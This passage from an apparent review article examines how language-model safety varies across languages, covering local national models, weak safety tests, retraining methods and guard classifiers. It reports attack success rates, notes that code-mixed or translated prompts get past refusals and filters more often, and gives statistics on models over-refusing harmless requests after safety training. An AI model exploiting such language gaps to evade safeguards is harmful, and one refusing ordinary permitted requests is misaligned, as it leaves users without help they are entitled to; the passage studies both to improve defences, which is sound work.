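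The gaps between languages are less reliable than the comparisons between models. The Russian set has extra questions about Russia, and the published counts don't include an English set. Questions about local subjects generally drew the most unsafe answers, so if the English set had fewer of them, every model would look safer in English. That could change the size of the gaps, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the smaller KazLLM lost more safety than Llama.

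### Does local knowledge make a model safer?

The adaptations of Llama3-8B that Chae and colleagues tested didn't clearly know more than the original model about the countries they serve. One argument for national models is that they should know more, including about what people there find harmful. On multiple-choice questions drawn partly from school and citizenship exams, Typhoon scored 45.8% in Thai and Llama3-8B scored 47.1%. In Norwegian, the Nordic model scored 61.4% and Llama3-8B scored 62.4%. Judging by the percentages, these differences amount to three questions out of 227 and one out of 101, so the adaptations were about level with the original.

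Multiple-choice questions can miss the main benefit of local training, which is better writing. On a 1-to-5 scale, Thai speakers rated the fluency of Typhoon's answers at 3.0 and Llama's at 1.0. But Norwegian speakers gave the Nordic model 1.3 and Llama 2.6, so the adaptation seems to have made its Norwegian worse. Only 15 people rated answers across all six countries. HyperClovaX scored 71.7% on the Korean questions, well above large models from France and China, although GPT-4o scored 87.6%.

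A model can know about a sensitive subject and still handle it unsafely, for example by repeating a prejudice about a group or practice. Azmi and colleagues wrote prompts about Indonesian religions, ethnic groups, historical disputes and supernatural beliefs. SahabatAI answered between 25% and 45% of these prompts unsafely, depending on the language variety, compared with 19.3% on the main Indonesian test as a whole. In Thailand, Ukarapol and colleagues found that prompts about Thai culture drew unsafe answers more often than general harmful prompts in Thai.

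### High scores from weak tests

Some reports that local models are very safe rely on tests that were unlikely to show otherwise. In *Inspect India Evals*, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2026) reports that Sarvam-M handled 100% of public-service scenarios correctly. The scenarios cover Aadhaar (India's biometric identity system) and other public digital services. They include requests a model should refuse, such as help forging identity documents, and requests it should answer, such as how to enrol. This design is good because it penalises both harmful help and over-refusal.

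However, the 100% score is based on only five scenarios. A model that handles 55% of such scenarios correctly would still get all five right about once in 20 attempts. Gemma 2 27B, a general-purpose model from Google, also got all five right. On a separate set of five harmful requests in Indian languages, all five models tested refused every request, so the results can't show whether any of them has a gap between languages.

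Sarvam-M did score 60% on questions about Indian law, history and public policy, while the other models scored between 10% and 30%. This large advantage may not hold up, because this test also had only five questions and Llama-3.1-8B marked the answers. The ministry's summary gives both Sarvam-M and Gemma 80% on a combined index of fairness and safety, but the detailed results give Gemma 83.1% and Sarvam-M 76.6%. *Inspect India Evals* describes its numbers as indicative and recommends at least 50 samples per test.

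*Schützen* (2026) compares 15 models on 3,978 prompts each in Bulgarian and German, but the judge it uses to score the answers is poor. BgGPT-27B, which its developers adapted from Gemma 2 for Bulgarian, gave safe answers to 99.57% of the Bulgarian prompts, second only to Claude 3.7 at 99.92%. Most of the other models also scored above 95%. *Schützen* takes this as a sign that safety transfers well even to a low-resource language when its speakers share norms with the English-speaking world.

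The judge's record undermines that conclusion. Llama Guard 3 labelled all the answers, and people had checked its labels on 1,462 Bulgarian answers. It agreed with them 88.1% of the time, which sounds good. But its recall, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, was 52.5%, and a judge that labelled everything safe would score 50%:

$$\text{average recall} = \frac{\text{share of safe answers labelled safe} + \text{share of unsafe answers labelled unsafe}}{2}$$

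The published accuracy, precision and recall together imply that people considered about 11% of the answers unsafe and that the judge flagged only about 7% of those. A score of 99.57% from this judge is therefore weak evidence that BgGPT is safe. The test also doesn't include Gemma 2, so it can't show whether the Bulgarian training helped.

One German model's low score is more informative. LLäMmlein-7B, which its developers trained from scratch on German alone, gave safe answers to only 84.59% of the German prompts, while every other model in the German test scored above 97%. A judge that misses most unsafe answers is unlikely to produce so large a difference by mistake. LLäMmlein had no parent model to inherit refusals from, and it seems to have had too little safety training of its own.

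Developers' own evaluations sometimes don't test the model's answers. *Typhoon 2* (2024) reports that the Thai team's safety classifier outperformed existing ones, especially on Thai subjects, on a test set of 9,587 prompt-answer pairs. That result measures how well the classifier detects harmful text, not how often the Typhoon model refuses. The Polish PLLuM team did test its model's answers, and the attack success rate of under 1% after preference tuning is the strongest developer result for a local model. Nobody outside the team seems to have repeated that test.

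Refusal rates and safety scores can also give opposite impressions of the same model. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) presents 5,717 Kazakh prompts written in the style of questions from children and teenagers. GPT-4o refused 28.2% of them, with rates from 5.5% to 53.8% across categories. In Goloburda and colleagues' test, the same model gave safe answers to 95.8% of Kazakh prompts. The two tests used different prompts and different measures, since a correct warning or a balanced explanation counts as safe but not as a refusal. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* includes no local model, so it can't show whether a Kazakh one would protect teenagers better.

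### Does public-sector data make a difference?

None of these studies isolates the effect of public-sector data. Each compares finished models that differ in several ways, including the parent model, the amount of local text, the instruction data and the safety training. According to Chae and colleagues, the developers of most sovereign models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders often can't tell how much official text a model was trained on. PLLuM's developers do describe theirs, but they didn't train a matching model without the official text.

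Sarvam-M's small gap and the Nordic model's high rate of harmful answers are therefore equally poor evidence about public-sector data. Either could come from safety examples that a developer included or left out. To find out, researchers would need to train models that differ only in the source of their text:

1. Start with several copies of one base model that has had no safety training.
2. Continue pretraining half of the copies on laws, parliamentary records and government service pages. Train the others on the same number of tokens in the same language, from sources such as news, books and websites.
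3. Give every copy identical instruction training and preference tuning.
4. Test them all with matching harmful and harmless prompts in English and the local language, and have native speakers label the answers.

If H is the percentage of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer, the effect of public-sector text on the gap between languages would be

$$(H_{\text{public, local}}-H_{\text{public, English}})-(H_{\text{other, local}}-H_{\text{other, English}})$$

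Suppose the models trained on public-sector text give harmful answers to 12% of prompts in the local language and 6% in English, while the others do so for 18% and 7%. The public-sector text has then narrowed the gap from 11 points to 6. It has also lowered the rate in the local language from 18% to 12%, which matters more to the people who speak it. If the models trained on this text had a rate of 25% in both languages instead, there would be no gap, but they would be less safe in both.

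The other text would have to be similar in quality and formality, because clean, formal writing might cause a difference whoever produced it. The test prompts should also include colloquial and code-mixed ones, since official text is so unlike ordinary messages. Repeating the experiment with copies that already refuse harmful requests would show whether official text weakens those refusals more or less than other text does.

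The amount of data needn't be an obstacle. PLLuM's collection of official and institutional text is about seven times as large as the entire mixture Microsoft's researchers used to teach a model Chichewa. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 20% to 15%, researchers would need about 900 harmful prompts for each of the two kinds of model. They would also need to repeat each training run several times, since models trained on the same data can still differ by chance.

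Public-sector data could also provide safety examples, but testing whether this helps would need a separate experiment. Ukarapol and colleagues already used such data to write test prompts, turning reports from Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center into requests for false information and basing other prompts on a government guide to Thai manners. Developers could turn similar material into training examples, with a refusal or a correction as the answer. To see whether the official source adds anything, they would compare the trained model with one trained on the same number of safety examples from elsewhere, and keep the reports used for training out of the test.

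## What additional training or filtering narrows the gap?

The most direct remedy is to add more languages to safety training, but when Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B on machine-translated preference data in 2024, it helped low-resource languages less than high-resource ones. Later experiments have cut harmful answers much further, but some of the resulting models refuse a quarter of harmless requests, and others refuse in a language they can barely write.

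### Which languages to train on

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the most controlled test of this, using the Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed. Their training set, RefusEU, pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal and a harmful answer, all written by language models. They trained on English alone, on all 12 European languages, and on two other combinations. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR, %) in the six large languages, such as English and Spanish, and the six smaller ones, such as Polish and Latvian.

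| Training data | Examples | 8B, large languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, large languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six large languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
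| Meta's own safety training | – | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Training in all 12 languages was safest for the 70B model, but figures from Krasnodębska and colleagues show that it was the worst of the four mixtures for the 8B model in the smaller languages. Their text says it was safest for both models.

The 12-language set also has 12 times as many examples as the English one, so some of the 70B model's improvement may come from the extra data. Training on 2,889 examples spread over the 12 languages would show how much the variety of languages matters by itself.

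The 8B model was also trained on one language at a time. After training in Latvian, its attack success rate (ASR) was 8.1% in Latvian and 35.0% in English. After training in English, its ASR was 0.9% in English and 6.2% in Latvian. English examples therefore worked better than Latvian ones even on Latvian prompts, although some of the refusals to those prompts were probably in English. Transfer was usually better between related languages. For example, training in Polish left an ASR of 5.6% in Czech and 19.6% in Latvian.

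None of the mixtures lowered the models' average score on a multilingual knowledge test by more than about 0.3 points. Their effect on writing was larger. The 8B model's fluency and correctness fell most in the smaller languages, where it did better when another model translated the request into English and the reply back. The 70B model usually became more fluent but less correct.

These measures don't include refusals of harmless requests. This is a serious omission because RefusEU contains only harmful prompts, so the models never trained on requests they should answer.

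### Learning to refuse in Hausa

RefusEU's models learned through DPO, the method behind the successful English-only toxicity training. For each prompt $x$, DPO uses a preferred answer $y_w$, such as a refusal, and a rejected answer $y_l$. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

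Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy made before training. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The constant $\beta$ scales those changes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training examples.

Before training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, the loss falls to 0.22 if the refusal becomes twice as likely and the harmful answer half as likely. But it also falls to 0.22 if the refusal becomes *half* as likely and the harmful answer an eighth as likely. In that case the model is less likely to write either answer, and the loss doesn't directly control what it writes instead.

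This weakness may matter most in a language the model writes badly. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes HausaSafeLM, a Hausa preference set made by machine-translating 10,000 English examples and having people correct 3,000 of them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on either the corrected examples or all 10,000, first with supervised training and then with DPO. They tested each version on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, with Gemini as the judge.

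| Training | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Helpfulness on harmless prompts (%) | Writing quality on harmful prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 25.6 | 0.02 |
| Supervised, 3,000 examples | 40.5 | 18.0 | 0.24 |
| Supervised, then DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0 | 25.5 | 0.02 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 0.35 |
| Supervised, then DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0 | 23.5 | 0.04 |

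The table leaves out the refusal rate on harmful prompts because it was 100% for every version, including the untrained one. Gemini could label an answer only safe or unsafe, so harmless nonsense counted as a refusal. For example, when a user asked about shoplifting from a particular shop, the untrained model gave a garbled description of the shop. Most of these "refusals" were probably deflections, like many of the same model's answers in Dahir's Somali test.

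Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that current methods more readily teach a model when to refuse than how to refuse fluently. Their results clearly support the point about fluency, since even the best version scored only 0.35 for writing. The evidence that DPO taught the model when to refuse is weaker. After DPO, the model scored almost the same as the untrained one on all three measures, so DPO may have undone most of the supervised training.

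Adding the 7,000 uncorrected translations to the supervised training made the model write better and refuse fewer harmless prompts. The larger set still included the 3,000 corrected examples, so this result doesn't show that human correction is unnecessary. The helpfulness scores are also generous. When asked what *dahu* is, one version of the model described an organisation that looks after animals instead of a food made from millet, and Gemini rated the answer helpful.

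### Why harmless examples matter

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) had much better results with Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore that draws on Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They started with a Llama 3-8B version of SEA-LION that had no explicit safety training. Their prompts came from Singaporean forum posts, so they contained real slang and abuse. They trained the model on refusals written by GPT-4o for the toxic prompts and on SEA-LION's own answers to the harmless ones.

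The researchers compared DPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. KTO can therefore learn from an ordinary answer to a harmless prompt, whereas DPO needs a worse answer to compare it with. They tested each version on 12,500 toxic and 12,500 harmless prompts.

| Training | Toxic answers to toxic prompts (%) | Toxic prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
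|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| Supervised | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| Supervised, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| Supervised, then KTO without harmless prompts | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

Supervised training produced most of the improvement. Adding DPO reduced toxicity slightly but made the model refuse 24% of harmless prompts. KTO avoided this problem only when its training included harmless prompts, so the training examples mattered more than the choice between DPO and KTO. RefusEU's models, which learned only from harmful prompts, could have the same problem.

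Lim and colleagues claim a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is an 83% reduction. The true reduction may be larger. The KTO model refused 99.6% of toxic prompts, so at least 8.3% of its answers must have been counted as both refusals and toxic. If those were polite refusals that the toxicity classifier misjudged, perhaps because they repeated an offensive word, little real toxicity remained.

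The training slightly reduced the model's other abilities, lowering its average score on a set of general English tests by about 3%. Singlish is a fairly easy case, though, because a model that writes good English can already handle most of the vocabulary. After the same supervised approach, Qwen refused at least 24.5% of harmless prompts in Hausa.

### Changing a small part of the model

Some researchers look for the parts of a model that matter most for safety and retrain only those. This changes fewer parameters than model merging, which blends all of them, and is more permanent than the calibrated activation classifier, which doesn't change any.

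One method, Soteria, identifies the attention heads most responsible for harmful answers in each language. Attention heads are the components that control which earlier words a model draws on as it processes text. Soteria adjusts only those heads, or about 3% of the parameters. Banerjee and colleagues, who developed it, report that it made models safer in all ten languages they tested, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, without reducing scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA. Those tests measure knowledge and truthfulness, so scores could hold steady even if the models refused more harmless requests.

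The same group has a separate remedy for code-mixing, which restores the influence of harm-related words when a mixed message weakens it. They estimate that it recovers about 80% of the lost safety. In their tests, code-mixing raised the average attack success rate from about 9% to 69%, so recovering 80% of that increase would still leave it at about 21%.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, change even fewer parameters. They build on the earlier discovery of neurons that contribute to refusals in several languages, but look for connections between those neurons:

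1. Find the neurons that contribute most to refusing harmful prompts, and remove any that are also important for answering ordinary ones.
2. Link two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together on harmful prompts, or if changing the first changes the second. The researchers call the linked neurons a safety pathway.
3. Compare the English pathway with the pathway in each other language to find the part they share.
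4. Train the model on harmful prompts and refusals in English and in translation, but update only the parameters in the English pathway.

The update in the last step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta L)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the change each parameter would need, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The mask $m$ is 1 for parameters in the pathway and 0 for all others, so multiplying by it leaves more than 99% of the model unchanged.

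The next table gives the average ASR (%) in English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. AdvBench-x is a translation of the AdvBench prompts, and MultiJail is the set that Deng and colleagues assembled.

| Model and test | Before | DPO | Shared neurons | Shared pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 12.3 | 11.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
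| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 24.4 | 6.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 34.9 | 17.1 | 5.3 | 4.6 |

The low-resource languages improved most. On AdvBench-x, the success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali. But the pathways added little improvement beyond that from the shared neurons.

Miao and colleagues argue that which parameters are trained matters more than how many. Their results support this for Gemma but much less for Llama. In a test with 12 languages, training the pathways their method found reduced Llama's attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 5.0%, while training the same number of random parameters reduced it to 9.0%. Most of Llama's improvement therefore came from the training examples. In Gemma, training the pathways reduced the rate from 10.9% to 2.5%, while training random parameters reduced it only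 to 9.6%. However, LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added parameters, also reached 2.5% in Gemma without any search for pathways.

The results for a third model, Qwen3-8B, are harder to interpret. Miao and colleagues report an average ASR on MultiJail of 8.3% after pathway training, but they give the starting rate as 15.2% in one comparison and 28.1% in another.

The researchers also checked for over-refusal with XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Refusals of these harmless requests fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. XSTest is in English, so unless the researchers translated it, these rates don't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests in Swahili. The models rarely refused exam questions in several languages, but this is a weaker test of over-refusal because few exam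 questions sound dangerous.

### Filtering with guard models

Guard models are an alternative to retraining, since a developer can add one without changing the main model. Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, compared their accuracy across languages with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful messages that the guard flags. On one test, Aegis-Defensive, an early guard, had an F1 of 85% in English and 67% in Bengali and Swahili. On another, it had 64% in English and 23% in Bengali and Swahili. It also raised more false alarms in the low-resource languages, so harmless messages in them were more likely to be blocked.

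Newer guards train on more languages. Qwen3Guard is a multilingual guard built on Alibaba's Qwen3, and PolyGuard's developers trained it on translated data covering 17 languages. For *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) instead generated about 870,000 examples for each of eight languages, including Burmese, Tamil and Thai. The examples are about Southeast Asian life, including food, festivals and politics.

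There were too many examples for people to label, so a language model judged each one ten times on a five-step scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The average determined the label, with scores from 0.33 to 0.66 counting as "sensitive". Native speakers checked a sample and found that about 8% of the examples were both poorly written and poorly labelled. Most of these were in Burmese, where the generator sometimes mixed in Thai and English.

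Tasawong and colleagues measured the guards with AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall across every threshold for flagging a message. A perfect guard scores 100. The table covers two sets of prompts about Southeast Asian culture, one labelled "in the wild" in the benchmark and one made up of requests to generate content.

| Guard | In the wild, English | In the wild, regional languages | Content requests, English | Content requests, regional languages |
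|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen (8B) | 98.6 | 94.9 | 53.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 98.7 | 98.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| SEA-Guard (12B) | 99.5 | 99.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

All three guards did well on the first set and poorly on the second, even in English. So the main difficulty with the content requests is cultural knowledge, and language adds to the difficulty for PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard. SEA-Guard's local training helped, but it still made many mistakes, scoring 61.7. Tasawong also led the development of the benchmark, so it may share some of SEA-Guard's assumptions about what is harmful.

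On general harmful prompts in the regional languages, SEA-Guard led Qwen3Guard by less, 93.6 to 91.0. In early experiments, adding general safety data to SEA-Guard's training made it worse on cultural prompts. A smaller team might not need the full dataset, since a version trained on 200,000 examples per language had a competitive average score, though it covered rare and local cases poorly.

AUPRC doesn't show how many harmless messages a guard would block in use, because that depends on the threshold a developer chooses. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *IndicGuard*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter guard on about 25,000 examples in each of ten Indian languages and English, most of them machine-translated. Its average F1 for prompts was 0.88 in the Indian languages and 0.89 in English. It beat CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual guard, but the test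 examples came from IndicGuard's own dataset, which gave IndicGuard an advantage.

Bramhecha and colleagues report that IndicGuard flagged none of the harmless prompts in XSTest. However, their percentages exactly match a test of 450 prompts with only one labelled harmless. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, so they probably mislabelled the other 249 harmless prompts. The guard flagged 263 prompts in total. If the test used the standard 450 prompts, at least 63 of those flagged were harmless, a false-alarm rate of at least 25%.

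### Code-mixed messages and translation

Neither SEA-Guard nor IndicGuard has a published test on code-mixed messages, although both serve regions where people often mix languages. Yang and colleagues tested older guards on MultiJail and on versions of its prompts that combined several languages. Every prompt in these sets counts as harmful, so precision is always 1 and the F1 score gives the recall directly:

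$$R = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

The table gives the approximate share of harmful prompts that each guard caught, calculated in this way.

| Guard | English (%) | Other languages (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 90 | 72 | 76 |
| MD-Judge | 86 | 23 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60 | 46 | 46 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67 | 62 | 60 |

The guards caught mixed prompts about as often as prompts in a single non-English language, or more often, though Yang and colleagues emphasise the drop from English to mixed prompts. Refusals showed a similar pattern, with refusal rates for mixed prompts often falling between those for English and African languages. The mixed prompts were synthetic, and few people combine so many languages in one message, so the results may not apply to ordinary Hindi-English or Hausa-English mixing.

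A developer could also translate each message into English before an English guard classifies it. Suppose translation preserves the harmful meaning in a share t of harmful messages, and the guard catches a share g of those. If it misses all the mistranslated ones, the system catches

$$t \times g$$

MD-Judge caught 86% of harmful prompts in English and 23% in other languages, so translating prompts into English first would help if more than 27% of the harmful ones kept their meaning. For Llama Guard 3, that threshold is about 93%. Translation is therefore an easy way to improve a guard that works well only in English, but it could make a multilingual guard worse.

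The *AfriGuard* results for African languages give some support for translating text before filtering it. But Banerjee and colleagues warn that this approach often misses harmful content, and that translation errors can cause it to misclassify messages. Local insults and code-mixed slang are especially risky because a literal translation can sound harmless.

### Languages left out of training

Nobody can collect safety examples in every language, so a remedy is more useful if it also works in languages it wasn't tuned for. RefusEU has the clearest test of this. Training the 70B Llama on the six large European languages reduced its ASR in the six smaller ones from 68.7% to 5.2%, though it was still 11.1% in Slovenian.

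Miao and colleagues tested their pathway method on Gemma by leaving one language out of the training data at a time. On MultiJail, the average attack success rate in the left-out languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. It fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. The training data for the Nepali test still included Bengali, a related language, so the Nepali result isn't evidence that the method would work equally well in a language with no close relative in the training data.

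IndicGuard's accuracy fell by more than the reported 4% to 8% or so in some of the six languages missing from its training. Its F1 for prompts was 0.88 in the languages it was trained on, compared with 0.84 in Nepali, 0.77 in Dogri and 0.75 in Konkani, so the drop in Konkani was about 13 points. The results also don't show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from transfer, because there is no score for Gemma before the guard training.

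The Singlish training also reduced toxic answers in standard English, from 19.5% to 5.9% on a separate test, but Lim and colleagues didn't test other regional languages. The Hausa study tested only Hausa. SEA-Guard's tests on unfamiliar material used images with English text and left out Khmer and Lao for lack of benchmarks. Soteria selects attention heads separately for each language, so a developer would need to repeat the search with suitable prompts for each new language.
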